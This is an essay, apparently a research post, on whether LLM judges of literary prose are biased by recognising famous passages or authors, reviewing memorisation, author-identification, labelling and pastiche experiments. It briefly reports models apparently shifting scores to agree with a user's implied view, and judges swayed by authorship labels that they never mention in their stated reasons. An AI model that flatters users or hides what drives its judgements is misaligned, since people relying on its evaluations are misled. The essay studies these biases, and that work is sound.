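*Beloved* also shows how much prompt length matters. Llama 3.1 70B had coverage of about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts (around 600 words). A judge reading a long extract has hundreds of tokens of context by the last paragraph, so the standard 50-token test may greatly underestimate how familiar the end of the extract is. I would calculate each continuation twice, once with the standard prompt and once with all the preceding text in the extract.

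### Why a model that cannot recite a text may still know it

The model may still remember the passage fairly well even if none of the continuations reaches 0.1%. A typical token probability of 80% is much higher than anything Cooper and colleagues saw in the unseen novel, but it gives the whole continuation a probability of only 0.0014%, which counts as no memorisation. They chose the threshold to avoid false alarms and describe their results as a lower bound.

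Asking a chatbot to recite the passage is an even weaker test. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that a model can store a text without reproducing it. Chatbots in particular tend not to reproduce their training data under the standard procedures, because developers have trained them to converse instead of continuing whatever text they receive. Researchers have recovered memorised newspaper articles from ChatGPT by training it further on other data, so the model had already stored the articles.

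A model can also have learned a novel's plot and reputation without memorising its sentences. A useful extra check is to ask it, in a separate session, what happens next in the story. I have not seen anyone run this check on literary judges. If the model correctly describes events that are not on the page, it has recognised the book, whatever its recitation score.

Testers can make the opposite mistake by counting matches that are too short. Cooper criticises the paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* on this point. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models with some extra training could reproduce up to 85% to 90% of a book. It counted any run of five consecutive words that matched anywhere in the book, and the researchers generated 100 outputs for each excerpt, about 100 times as much text as the book. The prompts also contained detailed summaries, which sometimes included the book's own phrases.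 A competent writer could produce a phrase like "two cups on the table" without having read the book. Cooper accepts that some of the recitation is real, with runs of hundreds of words, but argues that the usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, should apply. The paper also had no comparison with books that the models could not have seen, so it is hard to know how much of the 85% to 90% is coincidence.

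### Searching the training data

A few developers publish their training text. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, trained its OLMo models on an open corpus called Dolma, which anyone can search for exact phrases. A tester can search for several distinctive strings of about ten words from a passage, then for the title and the author's name to find reviews and discussions. The match counts can also serve as a measure of popularity.

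Finding a passage in the corpus proves that the model could have memorised it, but not that it did. Llama's developers trained it on Books3, but it memorised very little of most of those books. The model may also recognise a passage that the search doesn't find, because the corpus may contain another edition with different spelling or punctuation, or a review that describes the passage without quoting it.

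A model may acquire some memory of a book from scattered quotations alone. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 versions of OLMo, saved at different stages of its training, on four novels. Scores for two novels in the public domain rose sharply near the end of training, probably when the model reached the full texts. For *The Silmarillion*, which is still in copyright, the earliest version tested got at least one name right, and scores then changed only gradually. They took this to mean that the model was learning from excerpts spread across the web. So a tester can't assume that a model has no memory of a novel because the publisher kept the full text out of the corpus.

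Most judges come from companies that do not disclose their training data. An open corpus can give a rough idea of what was on the web, but it cannot show that a text was absent from a judge's training data.

### Naming writers from unpublished work

All of these checks can come back negative even when the model can identify a passage's author. *Truesight*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, offers a plausible explanation. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, and the writer's identity is often the best clue. As a model gets better at prediction, it therefore tends to get better at telling writers apart, even though nobody set out to teach it that.

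Kelsey Piper's tests in April 2026 are the best-known demonstration that a model can recognise an author. She gave Claude Opus 4.7 texts she had never published and asked who had written them. It named her from 125 words about political television, while ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. Claude also named her as the author of a school progress report, a film review and a college essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of her unfinished fantasy novel to identify her. To make sure Claude wasn't getting her name from her account, she used a private session, repeated a test through the developer interface and had a friend run one on another computer.

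Claude could not identify Piper's friends who publish little under their own names. When she gave it a message that one of them had written in a private chat group, it guessed two other members of the group, including Piper herself. She suspects that people pick up habits of style from their friends.

Other writers got mixed results:

- The columnist Megan McArdle, whom Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes, found that Claude needed 1,441 words of an unpublished romance novel and 1,132 words of a science fiction novel. For a eulogy, some passages of only 124 words were enough.
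- In *Claude knows who you are* (2026), Patrick Stevens, who describes himself as a very minor internet personality, reports that Claude reliably named him from two paragraphs about a move in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject he had hardly ever mentioned online. His prompt told Claude that it had already identified him in earlier tests.
- In the LessWrong comments on *Claude knows who you are*, one reader reported four successes and four failures, and thought that the successes came from the subject matter. Another found that Claude could identify the writer of a blog post from a long extract but not from much shorter ones.

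A text's subject matter can help a model identify the author even when it doesn't recognise the style. Piper points out that the opening of a political column greatly narrows the list of possible authors, and McArdle's eulogy may have kept some revealing details even after she removed the most specific ones. The romance novel and the jiu-jitsu paragraphs are better evidence that the model recognises style, because their subjects had little to do with what either writer usually publishes.

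A reader of Piper's article raised a different suspicion. Piper has a habit of asking new models to guess the author of a text. If her earlier experiments were in Claude's training data, Claude may have learned that a person who asks this question is quite likely to be Kelsey Piper. Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter:

odds of Piper over a rival, given the text = prior odds × P(text | Piper) / P(text | rival).

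Suppose a passage fits a rival columnist's style twice as well as Piper's, so the last fraction is ½. If Piper is ten times as likely as the rival to be the person asking, the odds are still 5 to 1 in her favour. Claude would then get the right answer even though the passage fits the rival's style better.

The suspicion fits the private chat message, which Claude attributed to Piper although she had not written it. It fits McArdle's results less well, because if Claude were relying mainly on who tends to ask, it should not have needed more than a thousand words of her fiction. Nobody in these informal tests counted how often Claude gives the same name for other people's writing, so we can't say how well it identifies authors. A better test would have a stranger submit 50 unpublished passages by Piper and 50 by similar journalists, all with the same plain question.

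An author's fame biases a model's guess about who wrote a text. A model asked to guess the author of an accomplished paragraph about slavery and motherhood will start with a high prior for Toni Morrison, simply because her name is so common in its training data.

These tests also suggest that a comparison between a celebrated novelist and an unpublished one is lopsided, because the celebrated novelist, like Piper, has left a large body of signed work and the unpublished writer, like Piper's friends, has not. Models' ability to identify authors is also changing quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 confidently attributed Piper's film review to Elizabeth Sandifer only a week before its successor correctly named Piper. A tester should therefore repeat the check with every new version of the judge, using extracts of the same length as those it will judge. An extract of 250 words falls between the 125 words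 that were enough to identify Piper from her column and the 500 or so that Claude needed to identify her from her fiction.

### Memory, style and fame

A model may name the author correctly because it remembers the passage or because it recognises the style. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, tried to separate the two using single sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 novels by 27 authors, published between 1839 and 1937. They asked Llama-3 8b, a fairly small model, to name the authors. It got 33% right overall and 88% for Dickens, but only about 1% for Marie Corelli, a bestselling Victorian novelist whom few people now read. Another model, Flan-T5 XL, named the right author for only one sentence in the test set.

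Hicke and Mimno then gave both models extra training on sentences labelled with their authors' names. Both models then got more than half of the test sentences right. On novels left out of this training, both scored about six and a half times better than chance. Flan-T5 could hardly name anyone before this training, so it must have learned something about style from the examples. Llama's score for Corelli rose to 62%, while its score for Dickens fell to 44%, perhaps because the extra training overwrote some of what it had memorised.

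The researchers interpret Llama's original 33% as mostly memory of the novels, because they assume an untrained model is unlikely to know each author's style. That assumption was reasonable for a small model but is no longer safe for large ones, since Claude has identified writers from texts it can't have memorised. A tester can separate memory of a text from recognition of its style by comparing results on an author's published pages with results on new or unpublished ones, much as *Neo-Classic* compared Tang poems with contemporary ones.

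Llama was more accurate for better-known authors, and its score for an author correlated at 0.65 with the length of the author's Wikipedia page. Berman and colleagues tested newer models, and all of them were more accurate for authors whose names produced more Google results. This relationship was strongest in the most accurate models. The best model got only about a quarter of the quotations right, but most extracts in a literary test would be much longer.

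A researcher who compares the average scores of recognised and unrecognised passages is therefore mostly comparing famous authors with obscure ones, not measuring the effect of recognition.

Matching authors for fame would not remove all differences in recognition. Berman and colleagues balanced their groups by number of Google results, but GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were still about ten percentage points more accurate for white men than for white women, black men or black women. If recognition raises scores, white men would get that advantage more often than equally famous writers from the other groups. A tester should therefore report recognition rates separately for each author instead of one average for the whole test.

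### Familiar text without a name

Even when no check shows that the model recognises a passage, the passage can still have an advantage because the model finds it easy to predict. The evidence for this preference comes from the experiments with chatbot answers by Wataoka and colleagues and by Awuni and colleagues, and the numbers are a reason to be cautious about applying it to famous prose.

Even the more predictable answers in Awuni and colleagues' work had a typical perplexity of about 2. A passage that only just counts as memorised under Cooper and colleagues' rule is much more predictable, with a perplexity of about 1.15. The preference for predictable text might keep growing as perplexity falls, which would give a memorised classic a large advantage. It might also level off, or even reverse if the model treats very predictable sentences as clichés.

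A tester with access to token probabilities can make a rough estimate of the effect. Here is how it might go, with invented numbers:

1. Score a few dozen passages that the judge cannot have seen and measure their perplexity. Suppose the score rises by 0.2 points each time perplexity halves.
2. Measure the famous passage. Suppose its perplexity is 3.
3. Estimate what its perplexity would have been without memorisation, using a model that has not trained on the book. Suppose that model gives 15, but its perplexities for the unseen passages are 1.25 times the judge's. The estimate is then 15 / 1.25 = 12.
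4. Going from 12 to 3 means halving the perplexity twice, so familiarity would add about 0.4 points.

If the famous passages scored two points higher than the unknown ones, familiarity would explain about a fifth of the gap. The first step is the weakest, because clear prose may be both easier to predict and better, so some of the 0.2 points could be a fair reward for quality. The third step is also difficult, because even a model that was never trained on a novel may have learned its famous lines from other sources. Cooper and colleagues found that Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce well-known quotations from one of them.

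A judge could strongly prefer predictable text without preferring prestigious text. GPT-4 filled in 49% of the missing names in *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which had the lowest literary rating in the Dutch survey, but only 2.6% of those in the Pulitzer nominees. Testers can use books like these to separate the effect of familiarity from that of reputation. If a judge rates pages from *Fifty Shades* much more generously than blind readers do, familiarity is a plausible reason, since the book's literary reputation is unlikely to help. If the judge is generous only to prize-winning novels that it has barely memorised, reputation is the more likely explanation, although a difference in taste could also explain it.

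## Measuring how far reputation moves the score

The simplest way to test whether a name affects a judge is a label experiment. In the full version, the judge scores the same text with its true author or origin, with a false one, and with no label. If the scores differ consistently, the label must be the reason.

Muzafer Sherif ran a similar experiment on people in the early 1930s, described in *An Experimental Study of Stereotypes*. He had students rank sixteen well-known authors by how much they liked them. A month later, the students ranked sixteen short passages, each with one of those names underneath. Robert Louis Stevenson had written all the passages, which nobody suspected. Among 25 Harvard students who made no special effort to ignore the names, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.45. Among eight who did make an effort, it was −0.03. Those eight chose to ignore the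 names, so we can't tell whether instructing the others to do so would have worked.

Bar-Hillel and colleagues put the names of either famous or invented poets on real poems and on imitations they had written quickly themselves. Readers then scored the poems from 0 to 100. A famous name raised the average score by six points, from 70 to 76, while the real poems and the imitations both averaged 73.

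Ideally we would have the same result for LLM judges, but most experiments on them compare human authors with machines rather than famous authors with obscure ones.

### Queneau against GPT-4

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) reports the largest literary experiment of this kind. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 different styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story in the same 30 styles. They then asked 556 people and 13 language models which version in each pair better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw reversed labels.

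| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Shift from correct to reversed | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

All 13 models shifted more than people did on average. The 34.3-point figure combines two changes, because reversing the labels gives GPT-4's version the human label and Queneau's the machine label. Compared with no labels, GPT-4's version lost 19.6 points with the correct labels and gained 14.7 with the reversed ones.

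One exercise forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. The models still chose that attempt in 63.9% of runs when it was labelled as human-written, and in 28.9% when it was labelled correctly. People chose it less often with the human label (18.2%) than with the correct one (38.7%). These results suggest that a label can outweigh an easily checked fault, though each percentage comes from fewer than 40 judgements.

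The original labels differed in fame as well as in whether the author was human, since one named Queneau and his translator while the other named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin therefore reran the experiment on the models with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". Both times the shift was about as large as with the original labels, so it mainly reflects a preference for human work over machine work. If Queneau's name had added much, removing it should have reduced the shift. But this is only weak evidence that fame doesn't matter, because the contrast between human and machine could have hidden a smaller effect of fame.

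In a second study, 14 models judged versions written by all 14, and the shift was 25.8 points. When a model judged the same pair under correct and reversed labels, it changed its choice 32.5% of the time.

Even without labels, the models chose Queneau's version about six points more often than people did. Haverals and Martin didn't check whether the models recognized the book, so the gap could reflect its fame or just a difference in taste.

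### Other labels and newer models

In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) asked four models to assess three Italian stories that ChatGPT had written in the style of Roald Dahl. They labelled each story as the work of a human, an AI or both, and collected 100 questionnaires for every combination of story, label and model. The models rated the stories higher with the human or joint label than with the AI label. But the 3,600 questionnaires covered only three stories, and none of the labels named Dahl as the author.

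*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) compared more kinds of source. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one text from each of 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of short stories. Both models favoured sources in the same order as the judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, from experts down to unknown sources. The expert label appeared only on factual answers, so the ranking for fiction has three of the four levels. GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when it was labelled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model, and 62% when the labels were swapped. For Gemini the figures were 83% and 61%. Neither model ever mentioned the labels in its reasons.

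The larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits*, made the same swap on stories and found shifts of 7 to 45 points across six models. The models' reasons for choosing a story mentioned any label only about 2% of the time.

Both experiments also tested dates. In the follow-up, all six models favoured stories labelled 2025 over stories labelled 1950, by between 9 and 71 points. This complicates any test with famous authors. Virginia Woolf's name marks a passage as both prestigious and about a century old, and the two could move the score in opposite directions. A tester can control for age by comparing her name with that of an invented writer from the same period.

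Most of these judges are now old, but *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested three current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, on four of Popov's own unpublished texts. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". Each model scored each text 152 times under each of six filenames. Filenames that credited a language model lowered the average scores from GPT and Gemini and raised those from Claude, but only by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of ten.

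A small change in score doesn't mean the bias has mostly gone away, because Haverals and Martin made their models choose between two texts, and a small change can reverse a close choice. If a judge would give one passage 6.0 and the other 6.1, a label that adds 0.2 points to the first changes the winner.

Some texts showed larger effects than Popov's averages suggest. Claude's score for a book extract varied by up to 0.85 points depending on the filename. Only about a fifth of the variation in Claude's label effects was common to all four texts, and the rest depended on the text. A test with only a few passages can therefore find a large effect that wouldn't appear with others, or an average near zero because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. The effect also depends on how the model receives the text. Claude's own name raised one text's score by 0.69 points when the filename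 was in the prompt, but lowered it by 0.28 when Claude opened an uploaded file.

### Famous names against unknown ones

No published experiment seems to give an LLM judge the same unfamiliar literary passage under both a famous and an unknown author's name. The closest uses scientific abstracts. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) took 1,000 abstracts dating from after the release of the four models they tested. They attached a famous researcher's name to each at random and had the models score it from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, with and without the name.

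Many abstracts already had the top mark, so a name often could not raise their scores. Sajeva and Merialdo therefore focused on the lowest-scoring tenth of the abstracts. Famous names raised many of these scores, especially those from Llama 3 70B. The much smaller Llama 3 8B was less affected, perhaps because it had learned less about the researchers.

I would be cautious about how much of the increase to attribute to fame. The comparison was with abstracts that had no name, and Popov found that an ordinary person's name can raise a score by itself. The abstracts were also chosen because they scored badly. Some of them did so only because of how the model happened to respond to that exact prompt, so almost any change to the prompt would tend to raise their average score. Sajeva and Merialdo used settings that gave identical scores when they repeated a prompt, but a model can still react to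 an irrelevant change of wording. Putting unknown names on the same abstracts would deal with both objections.

They also tried invented CVs. A weak CV lowered scores more consistently than a strong CV or a famous name raised them.

Experiments on peer review have produced conflicting results about prestige. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports lower scores for quality when identical manuscripts were attributed to less prestigious institutions, in every field it covered. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), prestige had no detectable effect on either of two models. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL, gave average scores of 7.43 with no author named, 7.44 with a prestigious author and 7.38 with an obscure one.

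The most dramatic literary example involves an author's record of rejection rather than fame. In *When Evaluating Literary Fiction, Next-Generation Large Language Models Still Aren't Beating "The Gap"*, Michael O. Church describes giving Gemini 3 his entire 450,000-word novel and presenting it as someone else's manuscript. It scored 87 on a scale from 0 (the slush pile) to 100 (canonical). He then added one sentence, telling the model that "we" had already turned down other work by the same author 14 times, and the score fell to 35.

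Church ran each version once, on one novel, so we don't know how much the scores would vary without the sentence. A drop of 52 points is probably too large to be random variation, but it may not be purely an effect of reputation. The sentence says that *we* rejected the author, which hints at the answer the user is likely to want. Church himself suggests that the model may be looking for reasons to agree with the user. One could test this by saying that a different publisher had rejected the author. If the score recovered, the drop was mostly due to the model agreeing with the user.

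For a proper test of literary fame, I would adapt the design that Bar-Hillel and colleagues used on people:

- Take a few dozen passages by unpublished writers, so that the judge can't know the texts.
- Score each one with no name, with an invented name and with a famous name.
- Rotate the names among the passages, so that no famous author always gets the best ones.
- Match the names to the period and subject, since a judge may not believe that Toni Morrison wrote a thriller about golf.

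The effect of fame is the difference in score between the famous name and the invented one, and the effect of naming any author at all is the difference in score between the invented name and no name.

### Susceptibility and contamination

Even a perfect label experiment measures only susceptibility, meaning how far the score moves when somebody tells the judge who wrote the text. In a blind condition, the model would first have to identify the author itself and then use what it knows about them.

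A judge that shows no bias when blind can still be swayed by a label saying who made the work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a list of 200. The models then judged one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Without labels, the judges showed essentially no preference for their own choices (0.003 points), after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the harshness of the judges and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. But judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when told it was "your own" than when told it came from another language model, whether or not the label was true.

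A simple classifier could identify the right model from its choices 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. So the blind condition also contained a clue to the source, but the judges either didn't notice it or didn't use it.

Multiplying the label effect by the recognition rate gives a reasonable first estimate of contamination, but the true figure could be lower or higher. If a famous name adds one point and the model recognises 30% of the passages, the estimate is that reputation adds 0.3 points to the average blind score. A model may give less weight to an author it has guessed than to one it has been told about, which would make the true figure smaller. It may also have learned to disregard names in the prompt while still being influenced by praise it saw in training for a passage it recognises. Label experiments would not detect that influence, so the estimate would be too low.

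### The title-only score

To look for reputation in blind scores, a tester first needs to measure each work's reputation with the model, using the title-only score. The tester should collect this score in a new session, on the same scale as in the main test, with a prompt that asks for a best estimate even if the work is unfamiliar. The test should also include some invented authors and titles, because their average score provides a baseline for works with no reputation. If *Beloved* gets 9.5 and the invented novels average 6, its reputation adds 3.5 points to its title-only score.

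A title-only score doesn't always measure reputation alone. If a model has memorised most of a book, as Llama 3.1 70B has with *1984*, its score might partly reflect the prose. The score also applies to the whole book, while the test may use a dull page.

There is good evidence that models' judgements of fame track how often names appear in their training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. They showed the models two names at a time and asked which was more popular. The rankings from the larger model's answers correlated with the counts at 0.795 on average, and at 0.775 for works of art.

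Those correlations are high partly because of how Mozafari and colleagues chose the names. They took half from the most frequent names in their sample and half from the least frequent, and the two groups are easy to tell apart. Within the art category, the correlation was only 0.389 among the frequent names and 0.307 among the rare ones. A title-only score should therefore separate a celebrated novel from an unknown one well, but I wouldn't rely on it to rank Morrison against Faulkner.

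Comparing pairs also worked better than asking for a number. When the models rated popularity from 0 to 1,000, the average correlation was 0.753 for the larger model and 0.614 for the smaller one, which reached 0.737 with pairs. A tester who needs fine distinctions could collect title-only judgements in pairs as well.

Mozafari and colleagues asked only about popularity, which is different from quality. *Fifty Shades of Grey*, for example, is extremely popular and has a terrible literary reputation. But fame can influence answers to questions that aren't about fame. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) changed the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions so that they were all more famous than the right one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, although several smaller models did no worse. It is worth asking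 a literary judge to rate popularity and quality separately, to see whether it confuses them.

### Comparing it with blind scores

The title-only score becomes useful next to two other numbers for the same passage: the model's blind score and the average rating from blind human readers. Here are some invented figures:

| Passage from | Title-only score | Model's blind score | People's blind rating |
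|---|---|---|---|
| A prize-winning novel | 9 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| A forgotten novel | 6 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| A widely mocked bestseller | 4 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

People liked the three pages equally, but the model's blind scores follow the books' reputations. With a larger set of passages, a tester can estimate the pattern with a regression:

model's blind score = *a* + *b* × (people's blind rating) + *c* × (title-only score).

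The number *c* is how much the model's score rises with each extra point of reputation, among passages that people rated equally. In the table it is 0.5.

A positive *c* suggests contamination but doesn't prove it. Blind ratings by a few dozen readers are a noisy measure of quality, and if a famous page is better in ways those readers missed, the analysis will attribute the difference to the title-only score. The model may also have learned its taste from the critics.

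One check is to calculate *c* separately for the passages the model can't identify. Shared taste and missed quality should produce a positive *c* there too, while recognition can't. If *c* is 0.5 for the passages it recognises and 0.4 for the others, the model probably just agrees with the critics. If the values are 0.5 and 0.1, most of the pattern depends on recognition.

The title-only score is also a poor predictor of how many points a name will add once there is a text to read. Bar-Hillel and colleagues asked people who had not been shown a poem to guess how much Yehuda Amichai's name would add to a poem's rating. The average guess was 30 points. When other people read one of his poems, the name raised its rating by 9 points, from 54 to 63.

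### Adding the true name

Another test, which nobody seems to have tried on literary judges, uses labels to look for reputation that is already in the blind score. The tester scores famous authors' passages blind, then scores them again with the true author's name. For each passage,

lift = score with the name − blind score.

The tester then compares passages that the model recognised in the earlier checks with passages that it didn't. If the model has already worked out that Morrison wrote a page, telling it so gives it no new information, and the score should hardly change. If it hasn't, her name is news. With invented numbers:

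| Passages | Blind score | With the true name | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 8.4 | 8.5 | 0.1 |
| Not recognised | 7.0 | 7.8 | 0.8 |

If the author's name would have added 0.8 points in both groups, about 0.7 of those points were already in the blind scores for the recognised passages. Ideally, both groups should come from the same authors, so that the names are equally famous. The label should give only the author's name, because a title might carry its own reputation.

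A scale ceiling could produce the same table. Recognised passages tend to have high scores, and a judge that rarely goes above 8.5 can't raise an 8.4 by much, whatever it is told about the author. This is likely in practice. When Moëll gave DeepSeek R1 30 texts, it named the source of six, all from the top two quality categories. A wider scale won't necessarily help, because models tend to use only a few of the available marks. In Popov's experiment, three values made up 76% of Claude's scores, even though it could use one decimal place.

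To reduce the effect of the scale's upper limit, the tester can compare recognised passages only with unrecognised ones that have similar blind scores. The tester can also use pairwise comparisons, because a passage that wins 60% of its contests has plenty of room to win more.

I would also add a cue that gives the judge new information about the passages in both groups, such as an invented statement that a panel of critics had just ranked this page first among 50. Suppose this raises the recognised passages' scores by 0.8 points, while the author's name raises them by 0.1. Then the scores had room to rise, so the ceiling can't explain why the name had so little effect. If neither cue changes the scores, the test has failed for that judge, and the tester needs passages with lower scores.

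## Altering famous passages so that they are no longer recognised

A tester can change a passage until the model no longer recognises it, instead of adding a name to it. If recognition was raising the score, the score should fall. But it may also fall because the new version is worse. For example, rewriting the first page of *Beloved* thoroughly enough that a model no longer recognises it would probably also make it worse.

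Moëll's study, published in July 2026, addresses this most directly. Moëll compared famous openings with imitations of them, and deliberately damaged famous pages to see how far their scores would drop.

### Thirty texts in six tiers

Moëll collected 30 texts, five in each of six tiers. The top tier contained the openings of five novels, and the second contained magazine journalism by writers such as Joan Didion and George Orwell. The other four tiers, in descending order, were news reports, blogs, social media posts and anonymous forum posts. DeepSeek R1 put 24 of the 30 texts in the right tier and scored each text out of ten.

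The model named the author or the work in its reasoning for six texts: four novels, by Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Kazuo Ishiguro and Virginia Woolf; Orwell's "Shooting an Elephant"; and Gay Talese's profile of Frank Sinatra. It named nobody in the lower four tiers. The four novels it named averaged 9.5, while the fifth, James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, which it did not name, got 8. Among the journalists' texts, those it named averaged 8.5 and the others 8.0.

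A recognition effect would produce these numbers, but so would a preference for the other four openings over Baldwin's that had nothing to do with recognition. With only one unrecognised novel, we can't tell which explanation is right. Baldwin's novel is also famous, and DeepSeek may have recognised it even though its answer didn't indicate this.

Moëll also notes that the model promoted Orwell and Didion from journalism to literature, and suggests that their reputations overrode the genre. I don't find this persuasive. Both writers have a place in the literary canon, so the model was arguably right, as Moëll acknowledges. Didion is also not among the six sources that the model named, so explicit recognition can't explain her promotion.

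### Imitations of the five novelists

Moëll then wrote a pastiche of each novelist with new characters and a new subject. The Morrison pastiche, for example, is about a barn that "held the weight of every scream". These are the scores from the first run:

| Author | Original | Pastiche | Change | Did the model name the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison | 9 | 9 | 0 | yes |
| García Márquez | 10 | 8 | −2 | yes |
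| Woolf | 10 | 8 | −2 | yes |
| Ishiguro | 9 | 7 | −2 | yes |
| Baldwin | 8 | 8 | 0 | no |

The pastiches scored 1.2 points lower than the originals on average. Over five further runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the pastiches 7.8, a gap of 1.5 points.

The four novels that the model recognised lost 1.5 points on average and the one it didn't recognise lost nothing, which partly fits a recognition effect. But Morrison lost nothing either, although the model had named her. The simplest explanation for the gap is that the pastiches were worse than the originals, which Moëll readily admits. The pastiches' scores also varied a great deal, with the Morrison pastiche averaging 9.0 over the five runs and the Ishiguro pastiche 5.8. None of the pastiches had a reputation of its own, so reputation can't explain this difference of 3.2 points, which is more than twice as large as the gap it might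 explain.

A pastiche can also keep the reputation it was meant to remove. If DeepSeek took the barn passage for Morrison's work without saying so, the passage may have benefited from her standing. Moëll found no author's name in the model's reasoning about the pastiches in the first run. The automatic check Moëll used for later runs is inconclusive because it reacted to words as general as "nobel". Morrison's zero could therefore mean that recognition adds nothing, that the pastiche was excellent, or that the model mistook it for her writing.

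### Damaging the originals

For the second experiment, Moëll took passages from *Beloved*, *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, *Mrs Dalloway*, *The Great Gatsby* and *1984* and made six damaged versions of each. DeepSeek scored every version in five runs.

| What Moëll changed | Average loss (points out of ten) |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary: common synonyms for unusual words | 0.41 |
| Imagery: no metaphors or sensory details | 0.56 |
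| Rhythm: short sentences of equal length | 1.99 |
| Voice: neutral, generic prose | 2.34 |
| Structure: simpler, fragmented sentences | 2.78 |
| All of these together | 5.64 |

These losses show that the model doesn't just identify the book and give it its usual mark regardless of what is on the page. The generic version of *Beloved* lost 1.7 points even though it still describes a haunted house called 124, which is probably enough to identify the novel.

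Recognition could still account for part of the lost score. Suppose the model adds one point whenever it recognises a classic. It may well fail to recognise the version with all the changes, which begins "The house was bad. It had bad feelings". That version could then lose one point for the missing bonus and the rest for its worse prose. The experiment can't distinguish this from a case where there is no bonus and the whole loss is due to the prose.

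The small loss from simpler vocabulary is no evidence against a bonus either. The simplified version begins "124 was mean. Full of a baby's anger", and a model trained on the novel will probably still recognise it. Both scores would then include the bonus, which would cancel when one is subtracted from the other. As Moëll suggests, the loss may even have been so small because the model recognised Morrison's writing and scored it accordingly.

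The study also has less data than it appears to. Each average in the table comes from 25 results, but these are five passages scored five times each. Moëll's significance tests give probabilities as low as 6 in 100 million that such losses would arise by chance, which is possible only if all 25 results are treated as independent. They aren't independent, because the model usually gives a passage the same score each time. In the first experiment, four of the five novel openings got the same score in every run. With one average per passage, the same two-sided test could not give a probability below 6.25%, even if all five passages lost points.

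Moëll repeated the experiment once with a second model, QwQ 32B. Changing the vocabulary again lowered scores least, by 0.40 points. But a generic voice lowered them by 4.5 points and all the changes together by only 3.8, which is hard to explain except as noise. One voice result was also missing because of a connection error. Both models date from early 2025, so current judges may recognise more and respond differently.

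Moëll had no human readers score the damaged versions, and damaged only famous passages. We therefore don't know how much the same changes would lower the score of a passage that isn't well known.

### Four ways to hide a passage

Moëll's changes were meant to lower quality. A tester who wants to hide a passage has the opposite aim, which is to remove recognition and do as little other harm as possible. The main options differ in what they leave intact:

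| Change | What it keeps | What it destroys | What may still identify the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names and places | nearly all the prose | associations of the names, some rhythm | wording, plot, style |
| Paraphrase | events, most images | wording, rhythm, much of the voice | plot, unusual images |
| Translation and back | events, order of ideas | sound, wordplay, exact word choice | plot, wording that survives |
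| Pastiche | an approximation of the style | the text itself | style |

Changing names harms a passage least, though even a house number can carry meaning. Readers of *Beloved* often point out that the house number, 124, skips 3, and that the dead daughter was the third child. A first-time reader can't know this from the opening page, so changing 124 to 62 should not affect a human's blind judgement. A model trained on the novel may lose an interpretation it learned elsewhere, which is what the tester wants to remove.

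New names alone are unlikely to hide a well-known page. Of the agencies that read the disguised *Casablanca* script, 39% recognised it.

A paraphrase hides more, but it replaces the sentences that the judge is supposed to assess. If a language model writes the paraphrase, it also adds its own style. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that models often claim to have written a text when they think it is good. When they chose between two texts, their answers about quality and authorship each explained 61% to 89% of the variation in the other. The models may have been using quality as a clue to authorship, so this doesn't prove that they overrate their own writing, but it does make a model a poor choice to judge its own paraphrases. I would have a model from a different family than the judge paraphrase both the famous and the obscure passages, using the same instructions.

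Translating a passage into another language and back has similar drawbacks and two further risks. The judge may have been trained on published translations of a famous novel, so it could also recognise a version close to one of them. And if the translating model recognises the book, it may reproduce the author's sentences from memory when translating back. A tester can catch this by searching the result for long runs of words that match the original.

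A pastiche contains none of the memorised text, but it is the hardest of the four alterations to match to the original in quality. It is also the only one meant to preserve the author's style, which gives the judge a clue to the author's identity.

### Are imitations now good enough?

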